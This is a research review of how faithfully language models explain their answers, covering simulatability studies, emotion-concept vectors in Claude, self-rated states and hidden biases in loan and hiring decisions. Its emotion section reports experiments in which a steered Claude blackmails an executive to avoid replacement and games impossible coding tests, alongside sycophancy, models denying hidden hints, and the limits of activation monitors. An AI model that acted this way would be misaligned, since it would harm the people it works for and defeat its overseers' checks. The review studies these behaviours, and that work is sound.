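Very small models explain themselves badly, but size seems to matter little after that. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 3 Flash. Letting a model reason longer before answering also made little difference. In the Olmo 3 models, the gain stayed flat or fell while the models learned to predict text, then rose during the later training that turned them into assistants.

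These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to use self-explanations. The average gain was positive for all 18 models, and rewording the prompt for one of them barely changed it. But the gain was 42.8% on diabetes and only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where the explanations from all four Gemma models made the observers less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues also found that the gain fell as the paired questions became less alike, though they tested this on only one model. This matters for Chang's proposal because a rule is supposed to cover many texts that differ from the ones it came from.

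They call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers were wrong after reading it. For the ten models they list, this happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases. Some of these explanations may have been unhelpful rather than misleading, since the definition doesn't require that the observers would have been right without them. Still, an overseer who relies on explanations would be wrong in these cases whichever observer he used, so adding more observers wouldn't protect him.

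### Better predictions without faithfulness

An explanation can improve an observer's predictions even if it doesn't describe what the model did. A plausible reason for the original answer might remind the observer what usually matters in such cases, or make them take that answer more seriously.

Mayne and colleagues tested this by swapping explanations. They replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The outsider had never had access to the first model's reasoning, so its explanation could be informed only by the question and the answer. These are the results for the three strongest models in each family:

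| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with an outsider's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanation was consistently better than an outsider's, but the outsider's still provided 88% to 95% of the gain. So most of the gain doesn't require the explainer to know anything about the model beyond its answer.

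Part of the improvement may come from correcting an error that observers often made without an explanation, which was predicting that the answer would change when it didn't. The observer gpt-oss-20b made this error in 35.4% of the cases in which the answer stayed the same without an explanation, and in 18.2% with one. A defence of the original answer written by someone else could presumably have a similar effect. Observers that made this error less often also gained less. Accuracy rose by 11.9 points with Qwen3-32B as the observer, but by only 4.8 with Gemini 3 Flash.

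One of their examples shows how a model's own explanation can help observers predict its answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models disagreed on the paired question, which was about someone with more education and a longer time at the company. All five observers predicted a model's answer correctly when they had its own explanation, and incorrectly when they had the other model's.

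Mayne and colleagues attribute this advantage to privileged self-knowledge. That may be right, and the Gemma models had the advantage too, even though they don't write out reasoning before they answer. But the outsider always came from a different model family, and Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared nearly identical models. A close relative of GPT-5.2 might also have emphasised the employee's short time at the company, without access to GPT-5.2's reasoning.

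In the invented example about Keats, suppose the observer reached 79% with GPT-4's own description of the sad poems and 78% with Gemini's. Eight of the nine points would then have come from things any good reader could have pointed out.

A faithful report can also fail to improve predictions. If GPT-4 accurately reports that it ended a line in "tomb" to rhyme with "bloom", that may not help predict how it will handle a poem with neither word.

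Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that extending the measure from multiple-choice answers to free text is still an open problem, and they cite work by Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) on explanations for generation tasks. The yes-or-no questions about Keats are one simple way to do it, but the result would depend heavily on who chose the questions. If every question were about the sky, for example, a report that mentioned skies would score better than it should.

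### Answers that change from run to run

Herrewijnen and colleagues (July 2026) doubt the usual tests of faithfulness because such tests rely on assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Another is that a model makes similar decisions about similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar.

Herrewijnen and colleagues think language models undermine both. A model can give different answers and explanations when someone asks the same question twice. It can also respond differently to two inputs that a person would consider the same.

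A test that asks each question only once can mistake random variation for the effect of an edit. If a model changes its diagnosis after a researcher deletes a symptom, it might have changed it anyway. Matton and colleagues addressed this by collecting 50 answers to every version of a question and comparing the distributions, so a model didn't automatically look unfaithful because its answers varied between two diagnoses.

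Mayne and colleagues took only one answer per question in their main experiment, so the objection applies to them with more force. They did examine how much it mattered. For two models, they asked the questions many times and worked out how well an ideal observer would do if it always knew the model's most common answer:

| Model | Measured NSG | Highest possible NSG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% |
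| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% |

Inconsistent answers account for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's. The rest must have other causes, such as poor explanations or observers misreading them.

Sensitivity to wording is harder to rule out. Mayne and colleagues tested three prompts on Qwen3-32B, giving the model the role of a diagnostic assistant, a physician or a cardiologist. The gains were 27.4%, 29.9% and 26.3%, and differences this small could be chance. But they varied only the role, and Herrewijnen and colleagues also worry about details like spacing and punctuation.

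Asking a model to explain its decision may change the decision. ChatGPT classified 92% of Huang's sentences correctly when it only had to judge them, but 85% when it had to explain first and 88% when it had to explain afterwards. A feature report is less vulnerable to this if the question comes after the model has finished writing, as with Keats.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also distrust edited inputs. A model may refuse to answer because the text looks odd, or it may ignore the gaps and rely on what it learned in training. If another model wrote the edited version, the text may contain patterns that the tested model can use. The film review that kept a score of 0.80 with almost nothing left suggests that their concern is justified.

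If a verdict survives deleting the words the model cited, that can be evidence that its explanation was unfaithful. But the verdict may also survive because the model had other good reasons for it, or because the model reached the same answer by a different route once the words were gone.

Their arguments are strong objections to simple deletion tests, but weaker ones to predicting the answers to real, unedited questions. They cite the study by Mayne and colleagues, but explain in a footnote that they leave simulatability out of their discussion because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments of its own, but its conclusion that faithfulness remains questionable is still reasonable, given how much an outsider's explanation helped the observers.

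Variation between runs is an even bigger problem for writing. GPT-4 would rarely write the same sad poem twice, and it might list different features each time someone asked. A researcher could deal with this by adapting Matton's comparison. For each feature, she would record how many of GPT-4's reports list it and how much readers' average sadness rating for the poems falls when GPT-4 has to write without it.

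A researcher might find that GPT-4 nearly always lists dark skies among the features it used to make a poem sad, although its poems are just as sad without them. It might never mention short lines, even though its poems become noticeably less sad when it can't use them. Its reports would then be a poor guide to what makes its poems sad, even if each report accurately described its poem.

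## Emotional behaviour: what the model says, what its text shows and what is active inside

The tests so far compare a model's account with its text or with its later behaviour. For emotions, researchers can also compare the account with the model's activations.

Suppose a travel agency's chatbot has failed four times to rebook a stranded passenger. Its next message is polite and calm. When the passenger asks whether it is getting frustrated, it answers that it is happy to help. Meanwhile, a researcher with access to the model finds that the concept of desperation is strongly active. This invented case contains three quantities that can disagree:

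- The *reported emotion* is what the model says when someone asks about its state, here happiness.
- The *expressed emotion* is what a reader finds in the text, here calm.
- The *active emotion concept* is what a researcher measures in the activations while the model writes, here desperation.

GPT-4's list for Keats describes expressed emotion, and DIKE's tallies of emotions also come from the text alone. An active emotion concept is a pattern of numbers inside the model that can affect what it writes next. Calling the pattern "desperation" doesn't imply that the model feels desperate.

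### How researchers find an emotion concept

The most detailed study of these patterns comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They work at Anthropic and studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built an emotion vector, a direction in the activations that represents an emotion, in five steps:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless".
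2. Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each word, spread over 100 topics, about a character who feels that emotion. The instructions banned the word itself and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting.
3. The researchers recorded Claude's activations on each story and averaged them from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
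4. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This removes what the stories have in common simply because they are stories.
5. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main directions in which those varied, and removed these directions from the emotion vectors.

For desperation, steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$v_{\text{desperate}}=\bar h_{\text{desperate}}-\bar h_{\text{all emotions}}$$

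where $\bar h$ is an average list of activations. Real lists are very long, but two invented numbers are enough to show the method. If the average is (15, 14) for desperate stories and (12, 13) for all stories, the difference is (3, 1). If the neutral dialogues vary mainly in the second number, step 5 removes that part and leaves (3, 0).

The same vector can then serve for measuring and for intervening. As a probe, it gives a reading of how far the current activations *h* extend in its direction. In steering, researchers add some of the vector to the activations while the model runs:

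$$\text{reading}=h\cdot\hat v \qquad\qquad h_{\text{steered}}=h+\alpha\, n\,\hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the vector scaled to length 1, $n$ is the typical length of the model's activations, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. With activations of (12, 16) and a typical length of 20, the probe reads 12. Steering at a strength of 0.05 adds 1 to the first number, so the reading rises to 13. A negative strength lowers the reading. The reading of 12 means little until researchers compare it with readings on other texts.

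A probe can detect differences that counting words would miss. In one check, the researchers gave Claude messages from a user who had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and changed only the dose. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the probe's reading for "afraid" rose too. An emotion lexicon would have scored the messages alike, since only a number had changed.

Sofroniew and colleagues accept that some confounds probably remain in the vectors. For example, the vector for desperation makes the word "bankrupt" more likely, as well as "desperate" and "urgent", which suggests that it may also represent some of the money troubles in the stories.

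They also tested whether the vectors affect Claude's stated preferences. They had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Steering with the "blissful" vector while Claude read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. A stated preference can therefore depend on an active emotion concept, even when the activity is described in the same words.

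### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

The researchers then steered Claude in tests of bad behaviour. In the blackmail test, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Alex could blackmail him by threatening to reveal the affair unless he stops the replacement. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognises the test so readily that it never blackmails him.

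They also tested *reward hacking*, passing a task's checks in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Claude had to write programs for seven sets of tests that no honest solution could pass. One set required the program to add up a list of numbers in an unrealistically short time.

| Steering, at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards desperate | 72% | 100% |
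| Away from calm | 66% | 100% |
| Away from desperate | 0% | 0% |
| Towards calm | 0% | 0% |

Across all seven programming tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the strength of "desperate" increased from −0.1 to +0.1. It fell from about 65% to about 10% as the strength of "calm" increased over the same range.

Any damage that steering does to the model's output wouldn't by itself explain why steering in one direction made the behaviour more common and steering in the other made it less common. Steering towards "sad" reduced blackmail, as did steering towards "happy", so an unpleasant emotion isn't enough to increase it. Slight steering towards anger increased blackmail, but at +0.1 Claude told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. That doesn't count as blackmail, so the measured rate fell even though the behaviour was still bad.

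How much desperation contributes without steering is less certain. Steering away from desperation ended the cheating on the list task, which suggests that the ordinary level of the concept matters. Claude also blackmailed more often in versions of the story that produced higher readings for "desperate" before it began its reply. But there were only six versions, and the match was imperfect.

Other emotions affected *sycophancy*, the tendency to please a user at the expense of accuracy. One user claimed his paintings predicted disasters and said he was now scared to paint them. Claude normally suggested this was a coincidence and proposed sealing a dated painting with a witness. When the researchers steered it towards "loving" at +0.1, it called the supposed ability a gift and ended with a yellow heart. Steering away from "loving" made Claude less sycophantic but harsher.

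A feature report could have caught the loving reply, because its warm vocabulary and encouraging tone are on the page.

### Cheating in a calm voice

On the list task, the transcripts differed in tone as well as honesty. Without steering, Claude sometimes measured how far its program was from the time limit, concluded that the test was too strict, and left the program unchanged.

When the researchers steered Claude towards desperation, it found that the numbers in most of the test lists were evenly spaced. It wrote a program that checks ten entries and, if they are evenly spaced, applies a formula instead of adding up the list. If the eleventh entry were 999, the program would return a wrong total without warning. Claude explained all this like a competent engineer, and Sofroniew and colleagues found "no clearly visible signs of desperation or emotion in the transcript".

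Steering Claude away from calm also led it to cheat, but the steering visibly affected its writing. Claude interrupted itself with "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT.", asked whether it was supposed to "CHEAT", and celebrated in capitals when the tests passed.

Suppose someone had asked the desperate Claude which linguistic features it used. It could have accurately listed technical vocabulary, an even tone and short explanations of each step, but that list would have omitted the emotion concept that made the cheating more likely. Reading the text more carefully wouldn't reveal the concept if it left no trace there. The presence claim can therefore be true of every feature on a list even when the cause claim is false.

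Anyone who read the program could see that it checked only ten entries, and Claude openly described the trick. An overseer could have caught the cheating by looking at what Claude did, without considering its mood.

The evidence that desperation can be active without showing in the text is also weaker than the evidence that steering changes behaviour. It seems to rest on the researchers' own reading of transcripts, and blind ratings of many transcripts would be more convincing. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, says only that visible emotion was absent "in some cases". Emotion was visible in the blackmail test, where the same vector at the same strength made Claude's private reasoning frantic, with talk of being destroyed within minutes. A programming task may simply offer fewer occasions for emotional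 language.

### Monitoring activations and training models to hide emotion

If the text can be calm while desperation is active, an overseer might want to measure the activations directly. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest running the probes while a model is in use. A strong reading for desperation or anger could lead to closer checks of the output, a human review, or an intervention meant to calm the model.

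The paper's own results show why monitoring these vectors would be difficult. The vector for "desperate" was also active when Claude noticed that it was using up its token allowance, which is not an emergency. The vectors also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, so a monitor might wrongly flag a novelist's chapter about a shipwreck.

An alarm for desperation would also miss some bad behaviour. When the researchers steered Claude away from nervousness, it blackmailed more often and justified doing so calmly and confidently. The alarm might not go off in such a case. The probes may be more useful for deciding which transcripts to read first than for deciding what a model is allowed to do.

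A developer might instead try to train the model to stay composed. The researchers warn that punishing displays of negative emotion may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to conceal them, a habit that could spread to other kinds of dishonesty. They prefer models to mention openly any emotional considerations that might affect a decision.

The warning is a plausible prediction, but the researchers didn't test it by training one model to hide emotion and comparing it with another. They did measure how the ordinary training Claude received after learning to predict text changed the readings just before a reply. Readings for "brooding" and "gloomy" rose, while those for "playful" and "enthusiastic" fell. So that training changed the active concepts as well as the wording.

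### Asking for a number

A model can also rate its own state, much as a patient rates pain. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tested whether such ratings follow the model's activations, mainly in LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model with about three billion parameters.

They generated 40 conversations of ten turns on everyday subjects such as meal planning, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. After each turn, they asked the model to rate one of four states from 0 to 9: wellbeing, interest, focus or impulsivity. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so the conversation never included the model's earlier ratings.

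They built probes for the same states by having the model answer neutral questions under opposite instructions, for example to be sad or happy, and subtracting the average activations under one instruction from those under the other. They took the probe reading from the model's last reply before the rating question, so the question couldn't influence the reading.

The digits the model chose were nearly useless. When it always gave its most likely digit, it used an average of 1.1 to 3.9 different values, depending on the state. Its ratings of focus and impulsivity didn't change for long stretches of the conversations.

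Martorell and Bianchi therefore used the probabilities of all ten digits to calculate an average rating:

$$E[\text{rating}]=\sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,P(i)$$

Suppose that early in a conversation the model gives a rating of 7 a probability of 90% and a rating of 8 a probability of 10%. Later, the probabilities are 60% and 40%. The model would choose 7 both times, but the weighted rating rises from 7.1 to 7.4.

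The weighted ratings did track the probes. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. Over the 400 measurements for each state, the correlation between the ratings and the probes was 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for wellbeing, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. When the researchers replaced the probes with random directions, the correlations were between −0.11 and 0.17.

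These correlations can arise without introspection, because the model could have inferred its interest from a lively conversation, as any reader could. The probe readings come from the model's replies, so they may also partly reflect the tone of the text.

Steering provides a better check because the conversation stays the same. When Martorell and Bianchi steered the model along each probe's direction, the matching rating moved the expected way for all four states. Wellbeing, interest and focus shifted by 1.5 to 3.2 points over the full range of steering strengths, and impulsivity shifted by less. The ratings therefore depend on something inside the model as well as on the text of the conversation.

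A rating of this kind refers to the model's state instead of its text, and because it is a number, researchers can check whether it rises and falls with an independent measurement. A feature list can't be checked this way, because an entry such as "measured tone" for a calm letter is true whatever is active inside the model. However, a wellbeing rating of 7.4 doesn't help an editor decide which sentence to change.

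Martorell and Bianchi present ratings as a method for models whose activations outsiders can't inspect. In practice, users would also need to see the probability the model gives each digit. Most of the signal was in the spread of those probabilities, so someone who asks a chatbot how happy it is and sees only the answer 7 would miss most of it.

The results for other models were uneven. In an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the correlation was 0.93 for wellbeing and 0.96 for interest, but close to zero for impulsivity and slightly negative for focus. Outside the LLaMA family, the researchers tested only wellbeing, and the correlation was 0.49 in Qwen and 0.28 in Gemma. They had tuned their probes for the three-billion-parameter model, so they can't easily tell whether a low correlation comes from a bad probe or from a model that reports badly.

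They used steering to decide which cases to keep, and excluded two in which it moved the rating the wrong way. This is a reasonable way to test a probe, but it also removes some cases in which self-report may have failed, so their finding that average accuracy increases with model size looks a little too favourable.

### Does the rating concern the model itself?

Steering a model towards happiness might make it rate everything as happier, including other people's writing. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a comparison that can detect this. A steered model reports its own state in one condition and judges a neutral passage by someone else in another, under the same steering. An unsteered model also reads the steered model's answer as though a stranger had written it, which shows how much the wording reveals about the emotion.

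The self-reports reflected sadness and fear to some extent, but they did not identify pain. When the researchers steered a seven-billion-parameter model along a direction for pain, 69% of the reports read as sadness. A model might notice that something unpleasant is active but misname it, and an overseer who relied on the name would then look for the wrong problem.

*On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) also found large differences between emotions. The study steered Qwen2.5 models at one layer at a time and asked them to choose their current emotion from seven labels. At the best steering strength for each emotion, the matching label ranked first at 29 of 88 layers for anger and for happiness, but at only 7 for fear and 6 for surprise. The emotion a model reports therefore depends on which layer is steered. The low counts don't mean that steering failed,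 because researchers need only one layer that works.

A model's report may match its activations without being an accurate report of a state. After a user called Claude basically perfect, it replied that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable, and its readings for "uneasy" and "troubled" were higher than those of the version before its later training. But Sofroniew and colleagues found that readings just before a reply predict the reply's emotional tone, with a correlation of 0.87 across eight prompts, so the activations may have been preparation for an uncomfortable-sounding answer. Lindsey's injection experiments avoid some of this difficulty because the experimenter chooses the concept.

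### Emotion vectors in open models

Other researchers have looked for similar vectors in models whose parameters are public. *Gemotions*, a self-published project on Hugging Face, repeated much of the work on a compressed version of Google's Gemma4-31B. It used the same 171 emotions and the same number of stories, 171,000, but a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, wrote the stories.

In Gemma, near-synonyms such as "afraid" and "scared" had almost the same vector. The vectors differed most between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, as in Claude. The next largest difference separated stubborn and vengeful emotions from peaceful ones, whereas in Claude it roughly separated intense emotions from quiet ones.

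The effect on behaviour was much weaker. Gemma blackmailed the executive in 86% of trials without steering, 89% when steered towards desperation, 91% when steered away from calm, and 82% when steered towards calm. The project presents this as a demonstration of causal influence. With 100 trials per condition, the standard error of the difference between 82% and 91% is about 5 points, so chance could easily account for most of that difference. The high starting rate also left little room for an increase. The replication supports the finding that emotion vectors exist, but adds little to the evidence that they drive blackmail.

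One of the project's checks also shows that a probe is easy to misread. On average, "reflective", "lonely" and "desperate" had the highest readings, in that order, both on a large collection of general text and on conversations with chatbots. Neither collection seems likely to consist mostly of lonely and desperate text. The ranking may come from a constant difference between the stories and all other text, in which case only changes in the readings are informative.

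The results also depend on which layer is measured. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) compared 20 emotion vectors at different depths of SmolLM2-1.7B. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, their average similarity was 0.36 halfway through the model and 0.93 at the last layer. Someone who measured only the last layer might conclude that the model hardly distinguishes between emotions.

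The wording of the prompt can also change the result. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, gave Twitter posts to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and trained probes to identify one of six emotions. At the last layer, the probe was right 54% of the time when the model had only the post, and 79% of the time when the prompt also asked for the emotion. Asking for the emotion seems to make it easier to find, which is a good reason to take a reading before asking the model for a report, as Martorell and Bianchi did. Maheswaran and Desarkar also found that emotion directions built from one collection of texts worked almost as well on others.

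A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the distinction. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) studied seven open models on 36,308 Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions plus neutral. Probes recovered much of this detail from the activations. But when the researchers grouped the activations without using the labels, the clearest division was into two groups, roughly positive and negative.

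The models' own answers were even coarser. When Iyer and colleagues asked for the emotion in a comment without offering a list, the answers matched the label only 8% to 16% of the time. One model described a comment labelled "love" as a "Positive Emotional State", which isn't wrong but shows that an answer can omit a fine distinction present in the activations. The models were judging other people's emotions, and there is little reason to expect finer distinctions when a model describes its own state.

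### Active concepts and feelings

None of these results settles whether a language model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues explicitly leave that question open. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on these internal representations.

Claude's emotion vectors mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had bad news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The vectors also apply to fictional characters as readily as to Claude. The researchers trained another probe to detect lasting emotions that characters don't show. It identified hidden emotions in test dialogues 76% of the time, against about 7% by chance, but on ordinary documents it picked out passages with little emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe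 had probably learned quirks of its training examples.

A lasting state could still exist in a form that such probes miss. Claude can also use attention to retrieve an emotion from earlier in a conversation, so it may not need to keep one continuously active.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the resemblance to animal emotion is incomplete in another way. An animal's emotion changes its attention, decision speed and motivation together, but there is no evidence that Claude's representations have such a coordinated effect, although they do change its output.

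The model's self-reports are not much help either. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) cites research finding that more capable models' self-reported feelings agree better with their choices. It also notes Anthropic's warning that its models' reports about their welfare may mainly reflect training. A model that had learned to describe its activations perfectly could rate its "wellbeing" accurately whether or not it had subjective experience.

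## Ethical behaviour: the reasons a model gives and what its judgements follow

A text's wording is a better guide to its mood than to whether it is ethical. A poem that most readers find sad is a sad poem, but whether a text does harm often depends on facts outside it.

Suppose a widow asks an insurer's chatbot whether she can still claim on her husband's life policy. It offers condolences, says the deadline has unfortunately passed, and urges her to take all the time she needs. In fact, she has three weeks left to claim. A report of the reply's linguistic features could accurately list sympathetic vocabulary and a gentle tone. But the harm comes from the statement about the deadline, and nobody could tell that it is false by studying the wording.

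Harsh words can also be harmless. If a nurse asks a model to write a complaint about a patient who shouted racial abuse at her, the complaint has to quote what he shouted. A filter that looks for abusive words would flag the quote, even though it is the victim's evidence. It would also flag a novelist's dialogue for a bigoted sheriff, and gay friends jokingly calling each other a name that would be an insult from a stranger.

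An overseer therefore needs to know why a model reached a judgement, as well as how the model phrased it. Models readily give reasons, and researchers have compared those reasons with the factors that affect the judgement.

### Influences the reasoning leaves out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that stereotypes and the order of the answer options could change a model's answers without being mentioned in its explanations. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, cite this as early evidence that a fluent justification can misrepresent the cause of an answer. Those were early models, but the problem persists in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later work in which some reasoning models used a hint in a question to answer it while denying that they had seen any hint.

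Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for unmentioned influences in seven models that acted as recruiters, loan officers and university admissions officers. They didn't choose the influences in advance:

1. A separate model read a few applications and suggested attributes that might matter, such as religion or writing style.
2. A model wrote two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in one attribute.
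3. The model under test decided on both versions and wrote out its reasoning.
4. The researchers found the pairs in which the decision changed, and another model checked whether the reasoning had cited the attribute.

The size of an influence is

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{pairs approved only in version 1}-\text{pairs approved only in version 2}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

An attribute counted as an unmentioned influence if the imbalance was statistically significant and the reasoning cited the attribute in no more than 30% of the changed pairs.

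Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion, or about 92 extra approvals across 2,500 pairs. Claude cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the pairs where the two decisions differed. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the debt as insurmountable for one applicant but as outweighed by good credit for the other.

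One such pair proves little, because models' answers vary and the researchers took only one decision per version. The imbalance across thousands of pairs is much better evidence. Reading explanations one at a time wouldn't reveal it, because a reviewer who saw only the rejection would find a sensible remark about debt.

Some of the influences were linguistic. Two of Google's Gemma models approved loan applications written in a formal tone 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often, usually without giving the tone as a reason. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women. The hiring effects were mostly around 3 to 5 points, but *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports racial and gender differences of up to 12% in interview rates when researchers added realistic details such as a description of the company's culture. Telling a model to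 ignore an attribute may not remove the bias. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which used Japanese résumés, all five models still favoured women after researchers told them to ignore names and gender.

Grok 4.1 Fast appeared unusually open, mentioning one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But a model can mention a factor and still misdescribe its role. In loan decisions, Grok often mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a dismissal as a mention, so they would leave the attribute off Grok's list of hidden influences even if it had affected the decision.

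The method has other weaknesses. The rewritten applications may have differed in more than the intended attribute, although a quality check removed 42% of the candidate attributes for problems of this kind. An unmentioned influence also isn't always unfair, and the researchers leave that judgement to whoever uses the method.

### Reasons given before and after a choice

The timing of an explanation may also affect which moral principles it contains. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The models had to choose which of two people or groups to save. In one condition they reasoned before choosing, and in the other they chose first and then explained.

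A second model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Half were *consequentialist*, meaning that they judge an act by its results, such as the number of lives saved. The other half were *deontological*, meaning that they appeal to duties or rights, such as protecting the vulnerable. The researchers subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones, so a score of 0 is an even split. They also scored how often the models saved the larger group:

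| Order | Consequentialist minus deontological | Score for saving the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Reason, then choose | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Choose, then explain | 0.23 | 0.64 |

Consequentialist reasons therefore rose from about 53% of the total to about 61%. The experiment can't establish that the later explanations were rationalisations, because the two conditions were separate runs and the models made different choices in them. The models may have given different reasons because they were explaining different decisions.

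Still, it's odd that when the models chose first, they gave more consequentialist reasons but saved the larger group less often. These findings don't quite contradict each other, because the consequentialist reasons include saving whoever will contribute most to society. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model forced to choose immediately relies on learned associations with age or status, then finds a consequentialist justification. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

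They also found that reasons given before the choice correlated more strongly with how often models saved the larger group. This gives an overseer some reason to prefer earlier reasoning. The correlations compare whole models, though, so they can't show that a particular explanation was faithful.

A model that appeals to both theories isn't necessarily confused, since a thoughtful person might also count lives and then worry about fairness. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models combine ethical frameworks in systematic ways, including when they reach correct judgements, and that forcing them to use only one worsens their deliberation.

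Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six classic moral dilemmas, including one about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife. Other models graded the answers on Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with roughly 20% for people. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models have acquired the language of mature moral thought without the development behind it.

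High-minded language alone is little evidence for or against faithfulness, since a model could sincerely apply principles it learned from philosophy books. A mismatch between reasons and choices is more relevant. Overall, reasons and choices were fairly well associated, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B tended to pair high-stage reasons with choices the researchers considered lower-stage. I would not put much weight on that result, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons rather than choices.

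 Two people at the same stage can disagree about whether to steal the drug, so a choice has no obvious stage of its own.

### Stated values and the advice that follows

Suppose a man asks a model whether to leave a secure job and open a bakery. Asked which values its advice should encourage, the model picks independence, but it then gives advice entirely about savings and risk. Researchers call this mismatch a value–action gap. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found substantial gaps in six models, and the gaps varied with the value, the culture and the topic.

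Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested for the gap in open-ended advice. They wrote 4,941 scenarios and asked a model whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values, such as security and benevolence. The model then advised the user, either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning. Another model identified the values in the advice. These are the match scores on 500 scenarios, where 1 is a perfect match and random labels would score about 0.3:

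| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning made the match slightly worse in three of the four models. GPT-4o's reasoning often included values such as power and achievement that were missing from its advice.

Leaving a value out isn't always a failure, because good advice concentrates on what matters to the person. But the score treats a missing value as a neutral stance, so a model that endorsed independence but didn't mention it would lose points. The low scores therefore probably exaggerate the gap, though this doesn't explain why reasoning widened it.

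*Principled Under Pressure* (October 2026) found a more encouraging effect in models under pressure to act against their own moral judgement. Thinking about what was at stake before acting moved two models back toward that judgement more than an unrelated task of the same length did. Violations were about 30% of their level after the unrelated task in Llama 3.1 and about 72% in OLMo 3, although OLMo 3's reasoning rarely finished within the space allowed.

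The results are compatible, because breaking a norm is different from failing to mention a value, and reasoning about moral stakes is more specific than reasoning in general. Even when reasoning improves a choice, it may not describe that choice accurately. For example, Claude's reasoning about debt could have made its loan decisions better on average while omitting the effect of religion.

### What models report about their own character

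An overseer might instead ask a model about its general traits. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models standard personality questionnaires, then tested their behaviour. The tasks included a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of social bias, and moral dilemmas in which a user disagreed with the model's first answer.

Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that psychologists expect in people, which is close to chance. Models told to be agreeable rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their tendency to give in to the user changed little.

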